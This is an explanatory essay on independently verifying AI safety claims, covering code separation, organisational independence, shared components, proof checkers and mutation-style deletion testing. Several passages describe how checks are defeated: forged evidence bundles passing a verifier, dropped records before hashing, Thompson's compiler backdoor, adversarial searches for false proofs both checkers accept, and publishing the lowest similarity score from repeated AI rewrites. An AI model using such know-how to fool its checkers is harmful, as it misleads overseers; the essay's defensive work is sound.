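# Independent verification of AI safety claims: what separate code does and does not show

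## The claim, the verifier and the kinds of independence

Independent verification of an AI safety claim means that a program, person or organisation separate in some way from whatever produced the claim checks whether it is true. A safety claim is a developer's statement about how its system behaves, or about the measures that protect people from it, that is precise enough that it could be false. Developers often publish such claims in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Readers mostly have to trust them because the supporting records stay inside the company. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged and secured access to those records so that they could test whether a developer's claims were accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still found outsiders right to be sceptical of companies "checking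 their own homework".

Brundage and colleagues use "verify" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluating means measuring or describing a system, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, applies verification to events that have already happened or results already obtained, and validation to claims about an intended future use. Counting a model's test answers again can verify the claim that 30 of them were harmful, but it cannot settle whether the model is safe to put in schools, which is a matter for validation.

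A verifier is a program, model or person that checks a claim about a system and accepts or rejects it. It usually checks against a specification, the written statement of what the system, or the check itself, is supposed to do. Testing a program also takes reference answers, the outputs that the tester treats as correct. Testers call the source of these answers an oracle. It may be a person with a spreadsheet or another program, and it can be wrong. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, repeats a point from the testing literature that an oracle which always gives the right answer is out of reach in all but trivial cases.

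### An invented example

The company in this example and all its numbers are invented. The company wants to know how often its new chat model helps people to do harm, and its one-line specification for the test is to report the share of answers that are harmful. Staff send the model 10,000 harmful requests and log the 10,000 answers. An automatic scorer, itself an AI model, reads each answer and writes a label beside it in the log. It labels 30 answers as harmful. An engineer's counting program divides 30 by 10,000, and the company publishes a rate of 0.3%.

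The same engineer then writes a verifier, a new program that copies nothing from the counting program and calls none of its functions. It reads the log, finds 30 and accepts the claim. The company announces that it has independently verified its safety result.

It might also publish an evidence bundle, a package of logs, results and file hashes from which others can recompute the claim. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash.) The bundle format that Hill built records a hash for every file, states the headline numbers, and lists checks that tie those numbers to quantities a program can recompute from the files. The verifier is the only check between the issuer who supplies the bundle and the reader who relies on the published result. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a more self-contained archive for recording what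 AI agents do, which includes its own format definitions so that anyone can check it with ordinary tools. Nobody had yet tried this with an independently written verifier.

Two programs counted the same labels in the same file and both got 30. Their agreement is some evidence against an error in just one program, such as a loop that stops one file early, a misspelt label or a misplaced decimal point, because such an error would probably have produced a mismatch. But neither program checked the answers themselves, and both used the scorer's labels as reference answers. If the scorer detects only one harmful answer in three, the model gave 90 of them and the true rate is 0.9%, but the verifier still counts 30. This is a common-cause error, which the system and the verifier both make for the same reason, so comparing them does not reveal it.

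A little notation helps to place the gap. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a paper on software that AI agents write, borrow an older distinction between what people want and what the specification asks for. They write R for the requirement, S for the specification, W for the assumptions about the surroundings, and P for the program. Correct development then needs two things:

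S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

The specification together with the assumptions must guarantee the requirement, and the program must satisfy the specification. In the example, the requirement R is that readers learn how often the model gives harmful help. The program P is the counting program, and the specification S, as the engineer reads it, is to report the share of logged answers with the label "harmful". The assumptions W must include that the scorer labels correctly, that the log is complete, and that the 10,000 requests resemble what real users would send. The engineer's verifier tests whether P satisfies S (P ⊨ S), but most of the doubt is about W, which it does not test.

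The announcement could be honest, because some authors use "independent" in this thin sense. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026), a study of checks on digital identity wallets, defines independently rerunnable evidence as material from which another authorised evaluator can repeat a decision and compare the outcome. "Independent" here means that another evaluator can rerun the check, whoever owned the original test. The company's bundle could meet that definition on the day of publication, before any outsider had opened it, but a customer who reads "independently verified" will probably imagine something more.

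### Five questions to ask of a verifier

The single word covers at least five properties, and a person judging a check can ask about each on its own:

1. Is the code separate?
2. Are the language and tools different?
3. Did someone else interpret the specification?
4. Is the organisation different?
5. Could anyone have altered the evidence, or is part of it missing?

**Code separation** means that the verifier neither contains nor calls any code of the system it checks. A verifier can fail this condition by accident if it shares even one small function with the system. If the engineer had used the same function to open the log in both programs, and that function skipped any answer above a certain length, both programs would miss the same answers. The verifier in the example passes because the engineer wrote all of its code from scratch.

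**Language and tools.** A second-language verifier is written in a different programming language from the system, whoever wrote it. This guards against faults in a language or its libraries, such as a routine that rounds numbers unexpectedly, and makes one person less likely to repeat a mistake by habit. Sokolov wrote one set of 17 decision rules in Python, JavaScript and jq, a small language for filtering structured data, and ran each version on 36 synthetic transactions. All 108 results matched the expected ones. Sokolov notes that the mix of languages lowers the chance of a shared bug in the flow of the program but gives no organisational independence, because all three versions came from the same study.

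**Interpretation.** Before anyone can write a program, someone has to decide what the specification means. Suppose the company's scorer also has a label "partly harmful" and put it on 45 answers. The engineer read "harmful" narrowly and excluded those answers in both the counting program and the verifier. Another reader might have included them, counted 75 and reported 0.75%. A same-author verifier, one written by the person, team or AI model that wrote the system, repeats the author's reading. Sion and April describe the same problem when an AI agent writes both a program and its tests, which can agree with each other and both be wrong if the agent misread the specification.

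*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a real case of this, in a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit. The project computed every published count twice, once in Python from the source files and once with SPARQL, a query language, over a graph built from them. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three of the counts were wrong. One was the number of objects that the catalogues disagreed were still in orbit. Both methods gave 932, while a later reference count gave 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes meaning "gone" and treated every code missing from it, including those for docked and exploded objects, as "still in orbit".

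The two routes therefore used different languages but did not have fully separate code. The shared import does not fully explain the failure, though. If the programmer had retyped the list by hand in the second program, the two would have shared no definitions file and the answer would still have been 932. The check lacked a second reading of the catalogue's documentation, ideally by a second person.

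**Organisation.** Organisational independence means that someone other than the party under examination appoints, pays and directs the checker. Engineers have long associated it with the phrase "independent verification and validation". The usual shorthand distinguishes first, second and third parties. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the thing under examination, and a second-party check comes from someone with an interest in using it, such as a buyer. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the provider who has no such interest. The category depends on who controls the check, so a consultant who carries out an internal audit on the developer's behalf and under its control is still making a first-party check. A regulator that protects consumers counts as a second party because it represents the interests of users.

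Writers on AI do not all follow this. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency that buys a system, or someone the agency hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls any contractor of the developer a second party and keeps "third-party" for bodies that have no contract with it. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), even a different team inside the same organisation is a second party. So an auditing firm that the developer hires but does not control can be a third party in one document and a second party in another. Most simply, a third-party audit is an examination by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. This definition does not specify who pays, so a third-party audit can still fall short of organisational independence, and anyone commissioning one would do well to specify in writing who pays.

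**Evidence.** Every check in the example relies on a log that the company made. Evidence independence means that the party under examination could not have altered or invented the records undetected. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat this as separate from who controls the auditor and from which technical components the auditor and system share. They also distinguish altered records from incomplete ones. A hash of a truncated file is still correct, but it covers only the records in that file. Suppose the company sent 12,000 requests and dropped 2,000 of the answers, 90 of them harmful, before it computed any hashes. Every hash in the bundle would match, but the verifier would find 30 harmful answers in the remaining 10,000, a rate of 0.3%, when the true figure was 120 in 12,000, or 1%.

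### Separate code and separate organisations

Code separation and organisational independence are easy to run together, since a check by outsiders sounds as though it must involve a different program. It need not. There are four cases:

| | Same organisation | Different organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Same code** | The engineer runs the counting program a second time and gets 30 again. | A regulator appoints and pays an outside firm, which reruns the company's own counting program on the company's log. |
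| **Separate code** | The engineer writes a new verifier that shares no code with the counting program. | The outside firm writes its own program from the specification and runs it on the log. |

The outside firm that only reruns the company's program is organisationally independent but has no code separation. If the program had printed 3% and the company had published 0.3%, the firm would find the discrepancy, and the company could not stop the firm from reporting it. But if the program miscounts, the rerun will repeat the error. The engineer's verifier is separate code, so it could well reveal the miscount, but the company would decide whether anyone outside heard about the mismatch.

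Serious technical projects often check their own results with separate code, and careful authors label such checks as internal. *The small Davenport constant of the Heisenberg group of order 343* (2026), a computer-assisted proof in algebra, used a separate checker on all thirty of its machine-generated proofs, and a second version of its main program gave matching results on eight small cases. The paper describes this as "implementation-level separation, not an external human peer audit".

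Even in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, the firm's new program reads the company's log and relies on the scorer's labels. If the firm asks the engineer whether "partly harmful" counts and accepts the answer, its interpretation of the specification is no longer independent either.

The other properties can also occur separately. In *Axient*, a paper on evidence for blockchain-based financial systems, Nechepurenko (2026) gives a similar list, running from separate files through separate code and separately running components to a separate operator, and writes that "None implies the next". A company can get a second reading of the specification without an outsider by giving the text to a colleague who has seen neither the counting program nor its results. It can also have independent evidence without the other properties if an outside laboratory sends the requests and keeps the answers,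 but the company's engineer counts them with the original program.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that even organisations that are technically, managerially and financially independent of each other can license the same AI model and so share its blind spots. If the company and its auditor each ask that model to turn "report the share of answers that are harmful" into a program, both programs may leave out the same 45 answers, even if they are written in different programming languages.

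## Checking that the code is separate, and what separation proves

A second program is useful because most coding mistakes affect only the program they are made in. Suppose the counting program in the invented example stops one file too early, and 15 of the 30 answers labelled "harmful" are in the file it never opens. It counts 15, and the company publishes a rate of 0.15%. The engineer's verifier has its own loop, so it opens every file, finds 30 and rejects the claim. The mismatch does not show which program is wrong, so someone still has to check the log.

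Comparing the two programs' outputs reveals a coding mistake only under two conditions. First, the mistake has to change an output that someone compares, so a fault that appears only when a log is empty stays hidden until both programs run on an empty log. Second, the other program must not contain the same mistake. Programs written separately share mistakes more often than chance would suggest.

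Comparing the reasons for each verdict also helps, because two programs that both reject a record, one for a bad signature and the other because it cannot read the date, agree only by luck. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) describes a way of recording changes to an AI agent's memory so that outsiders can check them. It supplies two verifiers, one for Node (which runs JavaScript) and one in Python, that share no verifier code. On 72 test cases, the two gave the same verdict and the same main reason for it. Saidi takes this as evidence that the verifier is portable, and says that no outside team has repeated the experiments.

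The table sorts the errors that could lie behind the company's 0.3% by whether separate code would catch them.

| Error | How it could arise in the example | Does separate code catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | The counting program divides by 1,000 and prints 3%. | Yes, unless the verifier contains the same slip. |
| Altered result file | Someone changes 0.3% to 0.1% after the count. | Yes, if the verifier recomputes the rate from the log. No, if someone changed the log to match. |
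| Library bug | A library for reading files skips any line with an unusual character. | Only if the verifier uses a different library. |
| Misread specification | The engineer leaves out the "partly harmful" answers. | No. A second reader might. |
| Faulty scorer | The scorer detects one harmful answer in three. | No. Both programs read the scorer's labels. |
| Missing records | Staff drop 2,000 answers before they save the log. | No. Neither program can count what is not there. |

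People commissioning a check tend to overlook the library row, because neither programmer wrote the faulty code. Such a fault turned up in 2026 in Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a text. The bug was enough to make Lean display its "checked" marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem, although the core program that checks proofs was not at fault.

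### An inventory of shared components

Read strictly, code separation already excludes a shared library, since a library becomes part of the system once the system calls it. Hardly any verifier would pass on that reading. The practical course is to find out what the two programs have in common and decide whether it matters:

1. List everything each program imports, and everything those imports bring in.
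2. Add the parts that an import list leaves out, which are the compiler or interpreter, the connector that fetches the data, the test vectors (fixed inputs with known correct outputs) and the reference answers.
3. Write down the version of each item and where its code came from.
4. Mark the items that appear on both sides, and note beside each one what error it could pass to both programs.
5. Record who had access to the system's source code, its results and its tests, and when.

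For the engineer's verifier, the first four steps might give this:

| Component | Counting program | Verifier | Shared? | Error it could pass to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own code | Log utilities | None | No | |
| Parser | Python's JSON module | Python's JSON module | Yes | Misread or skipped lines |
| Numerical library | Python's built-in arithmetic | Python's built-in arithmetic | Yes | Wrong rounding |
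| Cryptographic library | None | Python's hash module | No | |
| Compiler or interpreter | Standard Python | Standard Python | Yes | Any fault in running the code |
| Data connector | Internal storage client | Internal storage client | Yes | Dropped or changed records |
| Test vectors | 20 invented log lines | The same 20 lines | Yes | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Reference answers | The scorer's labels | The scorer's labels | Yes | Every mistake the scorer makes |

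Although the engineer wrote every line of the verifier from scratch, six of the eight rows are still shared. Some of these deserve more attention than others, and the scorer's labels deserve by far the most. Python's arithmetic has had millions of users and is very unlikely to get 30 divided by 10,000 wrong, whereas the company's own storage client may have had only a dozen users.

Keys and expected hashes need the same scrutiny as code. Saidi's verifiers take the fingerprint of the trusted master key as a separate input, because a verifier that accepts a key just because it is in the bundle relies on the party it is supposed to check.

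The third step, checking the origin of the code, is easy to skip when two packages have different names and languages. Lean's official proof checker, for example, is a C++ program, while a second checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes lean4lean as "developed independently". According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, an entry on a website that runs Lean checkers on shared tests, it derives directly from the C++ program and is "not really an independent implementation". These descriptions can both be true, since a separate developer can port existing code. A bug in 2026, described later, showed why the inventory should list lean4lean as "ported from the official checker".

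### Clean rooms and rewrites by AI

The fifth step is to check that the people who wrote the two programs were kept apart. The established way to do this is clean-room development, in which one team studies an existing program and writes a specification, and a second team, which never sees the source code, writes a new program from that specification. Companies adopted it for copyright reasons. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a US court held that a rewrite made this way did not infringe copyright.

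If the first clean-room team studies the counting program and writes "count the answers labelled 'harmful'", the second team will write entirely new code that repeats the engineer's narrow reading. A clean room prevents copying of code, but the specification can still carry over the original's mistakes. Whoever writes a verifier should therefore work from the requirement, in this case a description of what readers want to know, rather than from a description of the existing program.

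AI coding agents make the practice harder to maintain, because the agent that writes the new code can usually read the old code too. Some developers have instead offered measurements of how similar the two programs are. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding, released an AI agent's rewrite of the library under a more permissive licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer answered that JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity to the previous version. JPlag ignores names and comments, turns each program into a stream of syntactic tokens, and reports how much of the two streams consists of matching runs.

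In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested what a similarity score shows by using rewrites that were deliberately not independent. They gave AI agents a working copy of an open-source Python project and asked for a rewrite. The operator pasted in fixed prompts and never edited the code. Each agent then repaired its rewrite using a fixed set of five or six tests that compared the rewrite's outputs with the original's. Of the 69 rewrites, 15 came from five agents and three prompts on one project. The other 54 came from three agents on six projects, with a prompt that asked for a ground-up redesign and three runs for each combination of agent and project.

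Of those 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity to their originals, and 34 of the 42 also passed all their tests. Six scored below 5%. All of these agents had access to the original code. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other. Twenty-two of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals, so JPlag could not distinguish them from unrelated code. The 1.29% reported for chardet is in the same range.

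The score was also unstable. In 7 of the 18 combinations of project and agent, three identical runs fell on both sides of the 25% line. Three runs of Claude on one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, and the choice of agent accounted for 0.1%. A developer could exploit this by running an agent three times and publishing the lowest score, which was 17.2% or less in every combination.

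Moumoula and colleagues then looked for other traces of the original, such as the outside libraries a program imports. Imports did not distinguish the rewrites from programs that one of the researchers wrote separately for the same tasks. Both had 54% of the original's imports, against 10% for unrelated projects, because anyone who writes a face-swapping tool needs much the same libraries. The comparison with separately written programs is the weakest part of the study. There was only one such program per project, and its author had read the originals, so none of them came from a clean room. The finding about low scores does not depend on these programs.

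A low similarity score shows that the text of two programs differs, and makes it unlikely that one is a lightly edited copy of the other. It cannot show that the second author worked without the first program. Verification also has a problem that would not come up in a licence dispute. The agents in the study repaired their rewrites until the outputs matched the original's. An agent that rewrote the faulty counting program this way could make its version omit the same 15 answers, and the resulting "verifier" would have a low similarity score and the same bug.

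The prompts, the session logs and the contents of the agent's workspace did settle the question of access. Anyone commissioning a check should ask for these records, and also ask how many versions the developer generated and how it chose one. Even a complete set of records cannot prove complete separation, because nobody can keep an AI model away from public code that was in its training data.

### Adapters and shared test vectors

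Even if the programs have different authors and different libraries, someone still has to connect them to the same tests. Frost (2026) did this in *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors*, using 240 test vectors from NIST, the American standards agency, and three public implementations of ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for two computers to establish a shared secret that a quantum computer should not be able to recover. The three implementations are one written in TypeScript, a C library called liboqs, and one that comes with the programming language Go.

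A central program passes each test to an adapter, code that translates the test into calls one library accepts and translates the response back. Frost ran every test three times, producing 2,160 records. In 1,650, the library could perform the test, and every result matched NIST's answer. The other 510 were for tests that Go's public interface does not support. Frost kept these in the totals as "unsupported" so that nobody could improve the pass rate by quietly dropping cases.

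The adapters are the weak point, because translation takes judgement. Some tests check whether a key is valid, but a library may have no function that checks this directly. The adapter for liboqs has to try using the key and check the result. The library returns −1 if it rejects the key, but it could also return −1 for an unrelated internal failure.

If the author of all three adapters had treated any error as "invalid key", a library that crashed on every bad key would get full marks on the tests where "invalid" is the right answer. So would an adapter that did not work at all. Three libraries with different authors would agree with each other and with NIST, but their agreement would be very weak evidence that they worked correctly. Frost avoids this by listing in advance exactly which responses count as a rejection and recording everything else as an error.

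That list is still one person's reading of three interfaces. The first version of the protocol understated what two of the libraries could do, and Frost added their key checks only after a second audit. Frost points out that someone could test for a shared mistake by writing another adapter without looking at the existing ones. All three comparisons also rely on NIST's answers, so a wrong answer there would affect all of them.

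Frost also checked that the comparison could fail. Changing one byte of an expected answer produced exactly one failure, flipping one expected verdict produced another, and one garbled response produced one error. This check takes little effort and is worth copying. It rules out a test program that passes everything, but it would not detect a misreading common to all the adapters.

In an AI audit, the data connector is the adapter. Suppose an outside firm writes a counting program that accepts only "harmful" and "not harmful", and the company's engineer supplies a connector that converts the log into the firm's format. The engineer has to assign one of those labels to the "partly harmful" answers and chooses "not harmful". The firm might have counted those 45 answers as harmful and arrived at 75, but its program now finds 30, and the report records that two separately written programs agree.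 The firm can avoid this by reading the original log and writing the conversion itself.

### The compiler

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a machine runs, so two programs with nothing else in common may still share whatever a compiler adds. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how far this could go in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three steps:

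1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler recognises the Unix login program, it adds a back door that accepts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both changes from the source.

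The source code is now clean, but the only compiler on the machine is the tampered one. Compiling the clean source with it puts both changes back into the result, so even a careful reading of the source code will not uncover the attack.

A tampered compiler could in principle alter a counting program and its verifier in the same way. Writing the verifier in another language may not help, because the same compiler may have built the software that runs both programs. The standard Python interpreter is written in C, and much of Node is written in C++.

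David A. Wheeler worked out a test for this, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a later dissertation. It needs a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code s, and the second compiler T, and suppose that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles s. The tester compiles s twice:

stage 1 = s compiled with T

stage 2 = s compiled with stage 1

Stage 1 will not match A byte for byte, because T generates different instructions. But it comes from the same source, so it should behave the same way and produce exactly the file that A produces when it compiles s. If A has no back door, stage 2 and A will be identical. If A contains Thompson's back door and T does not, stage 2 will lack the back door and the files will differ. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

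The second compiler must not contain the same back door, though it can be untrustworthy in other ways. Compiling the same source twice must also give the same file. Under these conditions, a match shows that A corresponds to its source code, though the source itself can still be wrong.

Few AI safety claims call for double-compiling, which makes sense where a capable attacker would gain a great deal by corrupting the verifier. If a reported rate of harmful answers is wrong, a scorer that misses two in three of them is a far more likely cause than a tampered compiler. Frost states that compiler back doors are outside the scope of the ML-KEM tests, and an audit can reasonably do the same. The inventory should name the compiler, and the report should state whether anyone tested it.

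### Small proof checkers

Separation is most powerful in checking mathematical proofs. A proof written for a computer is a complete list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the steps may take an enormous program or an AI model, but a much smaller program can check them. *Generative Logic* (2025) defines a system as satisfying the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if a small, independent program can check its proofs.

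Proof checking avoids most of the problems in the company's example. A proof with a missing step fails, so nobody can improve a result by leaving records out. The checker also doesn't have to accept a scorer's labels. If the checker is correct, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), no human reviews any proof, and the remaining review covers only whether the proof passed and whether the statement is the intended one.

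Lean checks proofs with a small program called its kernel. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a set of proofs about programs that run on a blockchain, reran the kernel to find any steps that Lean had failed to send to it the first time, and notes that this could not reveal bugs in the kernel itself. Finding those bugs requires a different checker. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a result in number theory, used both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Nanoda reads proofs through an export program, which the paper lists among the things a reader has to trust.

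Lean (2026), in a presentation on the language, argues that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean's own release notes support this. One set in the Lean Language Reference lists kernel bugs that could have let a false proof through unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena now tests about three dozen checkers, some variants of one another, written in languages including Haskell and COBOL.

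In July 2026 a false proof passed two of these checkers, Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI assistance and published it as a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. The developers' account, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on a discussion forum, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but had a different bug, and the proof used an expression there that the old version would accept. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for such definitions was ported from the kernel.

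The developers reasonably conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the kernel fix, advises users who might face malicious proofs to update both checkers. But the case weakens one of the usual arguments for a second program, which is that two unrelated bugs would hardly ever affect the same proof. That holds for honest proofs, but someone who searches for an invalid proof that both checkers accept can make the bugs coincide, and AI models are good at such searches. So separate code protects less against a party that can see both verifiers and keep trying than against accidents.

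Compiled code can also bring back components that a small checker was meant to exclude. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves how many multiplications it takes to multiply two 3-by-3 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. The calculation was so large that the main proof runs compiled programs and has Lean accept their results. A reader must then trust Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library as well as the kernel. In a small test, the paper's team got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement by using a library compiled from an outdated version of its definition. They reran about 1% of the batches without the library, and also built a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check.

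Adding more checkers cannot establish that the theorem is the right one. Suppose the company writes its claim in Lean as "the number of harmful answers divided by the number of answers is at most 0.003", and by mistake defines the log as an empty list. Lean treats division by zero as zero, so the claim is true. The proof takes a line or two, and every correct kernel will accept it. In the notation used earlier, the kernels have confirmed that the program satisfies the specification (P ⊨ S), but nobody has checked whether the specification covers what readers wanted to know.

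Lean's strictest procedure handles this by dividing the work. The person who wants the proof writes a "challenge" file in a trusted environment that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Somebody else supplies the proof. A tool called comparator then confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they rely on, and sends the proof to several kernels. The Lean Language Reference still lists the absence of human error in the challenge file as an assumption. The same division would suit an AI audit, where the party relying on the claim, or someone acting for it, can define "harmful" in writing before the developer counts anything.

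## Finding what a same-author verifier misses

A same-author verifier repeats its author's reading of the specification, as the 45 "partly harmful" answers showed, and the effect on the published figure can be much larger. Suppose the log instead has 120 answers labeled "partial help", which the specification does not mention. In these, the model declined the request and then supplied some of the information anyway. The engineer counts them as refusals because each one begins like a refusal, so both programs still report 0.3%. A reader who regards partial help as harmful would count 150 harmful answers, or 1.5%. If the engineer had taken that view, both programs would have reported 1.5%, so their agreement does not help us choose between the figures.

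Tests could expose the problem, but the engineer also chooses the test cases and writes the reference answers. Both programs score 20 out of 20 whether or not any of the 20 invented log lines has the label "partial help". If one does, the engineer writes "not harmful" beside it, and both programs match that answer. If none does, the tests don't check how the programs treat that label.

Other cases never occur to the author. The scorer might crash halfway through an answer and leave the label blank. An engineer who hasn't thought of blank labels won't handle or test for them, and since both programs count only lines labeled "harmful", both will silently treat a blank as harmless.

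An author who reads the specification correctly can still fail to test that the code follows it. In an experiment by Sion and April, an AI agent built a small service for storing documents and taking payments. Each payment request carries a retry key, a code that stops a repeated request from charging someone twice. In all five runs, the agent correctly tied the key to the user rather than to the login session, but never tested this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the key to the session, the agent's own tests passed every time. A later edit could have introduced the same fault without anyone noticing.

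### Checks that pass without examining anything

A verifier can also accept a claim because it never made the intended comparison. Hill calls this a vacuous pass. For example, if a program searches an empty log for answers that contradict a published figure, it finds none and reports success.

Such checks are easy to write and hard to spot. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 of them in their own catalogue of AI agent workflows, in code that had passed review and shipped. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but its search pattern covered only a list of known law reports, so it accepted an invented citation to a series outside the list.

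Hill learned of the problem in 2026, when an outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, got eight faulty bundles past the verifier. Hill had publicly asked people to rerun the claims in the evidence bundles. Five of the eight had false headline numbers, including one that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the true number was three. Every file matched its hash, but the verifier was recomputing the number from an empty record, so it found no mismatch. The other three bundles let content cross the bundle's boundary. D'Erme also found that the same bundle could pass on one computer and fail on another because the two decoded text differently, which is a serious defect in a format meant to give anyone the same answer.

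Hill accepted the fix, then spent a day attacking the repaired verifier by hand and got four more forgeries past it. In each case the verifier treated something missing or unfamiliar as acceptable. It skipped comparisons when a value was absent or of an unexpected type, gave an unknown severity label a weight of zero, and did not require every evidence file to have a check.

Two of these four holes were also in the specification, because Hill had written the lenient rule into it. A second programmer who followed the specification faithfully would have reproduced both.

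When Hill closed one of the holes by requiring a check for every listed file, the verifier rejected bundles from three of the five projects in its public registry. Four kinds of file had no check, and three of those were the human-readable reports, the files outsiders are most likely to read. Anyone judging an AI developer's bundle should ask whether any program compares the summary document with the data.

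### The deletion test

Hill next asked how much of the verifier had ever been seen to reject anything. The method borrows from mutation testing, in which testers damage a program on purpose to find out whether its tests notice. Here the damage is always the same. The tester switches off one of the statements that record a reason for rejecting a bundle. Anyone with access to a verifier's source code can do this:

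1. List every statement in the verifier that rejects something, and write down how many there are.
2. Run all the tests on the undamaged verifier. If any test fails, stop and repair it first.
3. Confirm that the verifier accepts a valid case, and that it rejects each of a set of bad cases for the expected reason.
4. Disable one rejection statement and leave everything else alone.
5. Repeat the tests and the good and bad cases. If any outcome changes, the tests have caught the deletion. If none does, the statement has "survived", and nobody would notice if it stopped working.
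6. Restore the statement and go on to the next.
7. For each survivor, write an input that this statement alone should reject, with a test for the exact reason. If no input can reach the statement, remove it or list it openly as an exclusion.

The engineer's verifier presumably has a check that rejects the claim when the recomputed rate differs from the published one. If all 20 invented log lines come with a correct rate, the tests will still pass after someone disables that check, because none of them includes a false claim for the verifier to reject.

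Hill's verifier had 112 rejection statements, 114 tests and 16 deliberately tampered bundles. These are the main results:

| State of the verifier | Rejection statements scored | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After D'Erme's fix | 112 | 37 | 33% |
| After Hill fixed the four new forgeries | 119 | 39 | 33% |
| After Hill wrote a test for each survivor | 119 | 112 | 94% |
| After further additions and tests | 143, with 3 excluded | 143 | 100% |

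In the first run, 75 of the 112 deletions left every test passing. Hill had made the 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could reject things, but on their own they caught only 10 deletions. They could have caught at most 16, one each, because deleting a statement makes the verifier accept a tampered bundle only if no other statement rejects it. A collection with one bundle for each attack the author has imagined will catch a smaller share of deletions as the verifier grows.

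The second row matters most to someone commissioning a check. Hill responded to the audit in the natural way, by fixing the four forgeries the auditor found and adding a test for each, and the score stayed where it was. The fixes needed seven new rejection statements, of which the tests covered two, and the number caught among the original 112 remained 37. The fixes closed four working forgeries but did nothing for the rest of the verifier, which improved when Hill tested every rejection. The score later dropped several more times, each time because Hill had added new rejections without tests, so the exercise needs repeating after changes. A full run over 143 statements took under six minutes on one desktop-class computer.

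Some of the jump from 33% to 94% was guaranteed, because Hill wrote each new test to fail if a particular statement was deleted, and the score counts such failures. Three of the four forgeries had got round rejections that were among the 75 survivors, which is better evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. Even so, the study covers only one system, and Hill wrote the verifier, designed the deletion test, ran it on bundles from Hill's own projects and reported the results. The only outside evidence is D'Erme's audit.

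The measuring tools also failed, seven times by Hill's count. The first run after the fixes reported 119 out of 119, but two tests had been failing before Hill deleted anything, so every deletion appeared to make the tests fail. In an earlier check, a script reported that the verifier had rejected all 16 tampered bundles. The verifier had not started, and the script counted any error as a rejection. Steps 2 and 3 guard against these two failures.

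Even a genuine score of 100% only means that the tests exercise every rejection written into the verifier. One of the four forgeries succeeded because the verifier lacked the necessary rejection, and deleting existing lines cannot reveal a missing one. After the score had reached 143 out of 143, D'Erme showed that the verifier would still accept a bundle when some of its evidence lay outside the bundle.

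### Wrong reference answers

Deleting statements one at a time cannot reveal a wrong reference answer. If a test expects the verifier to accept a bad case, and the verifier accepts it, the test passes.

In Sokolov's study of digital identity wallets, 108 runs in three programming languages produced no disagreement, but Sokolov wrote all three programs, the rules, the invented transactions and the expected verdicts. The European wallet is an app for official credentials, and the rules describe what a service should check before relying on one. The transactions state facts such as whether a signature is valid, so none of the programs had to check a real signature. Three of the rules are Sokolov's own proposals, not adopted requirements for the wallet, and all three programs would apply them correctly even if they were bad rules.

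Sokolov takes the agreement to show only that programs in quite different styles can implement the rules and get consistent results. It does not show whether any real product is correct, and the test cases, expected verdicts and programs "could share the same conceptual mistake". Sokolov recommends adding test cases by outside authors and deliberate faults, then running at least three independent products on the same cases.

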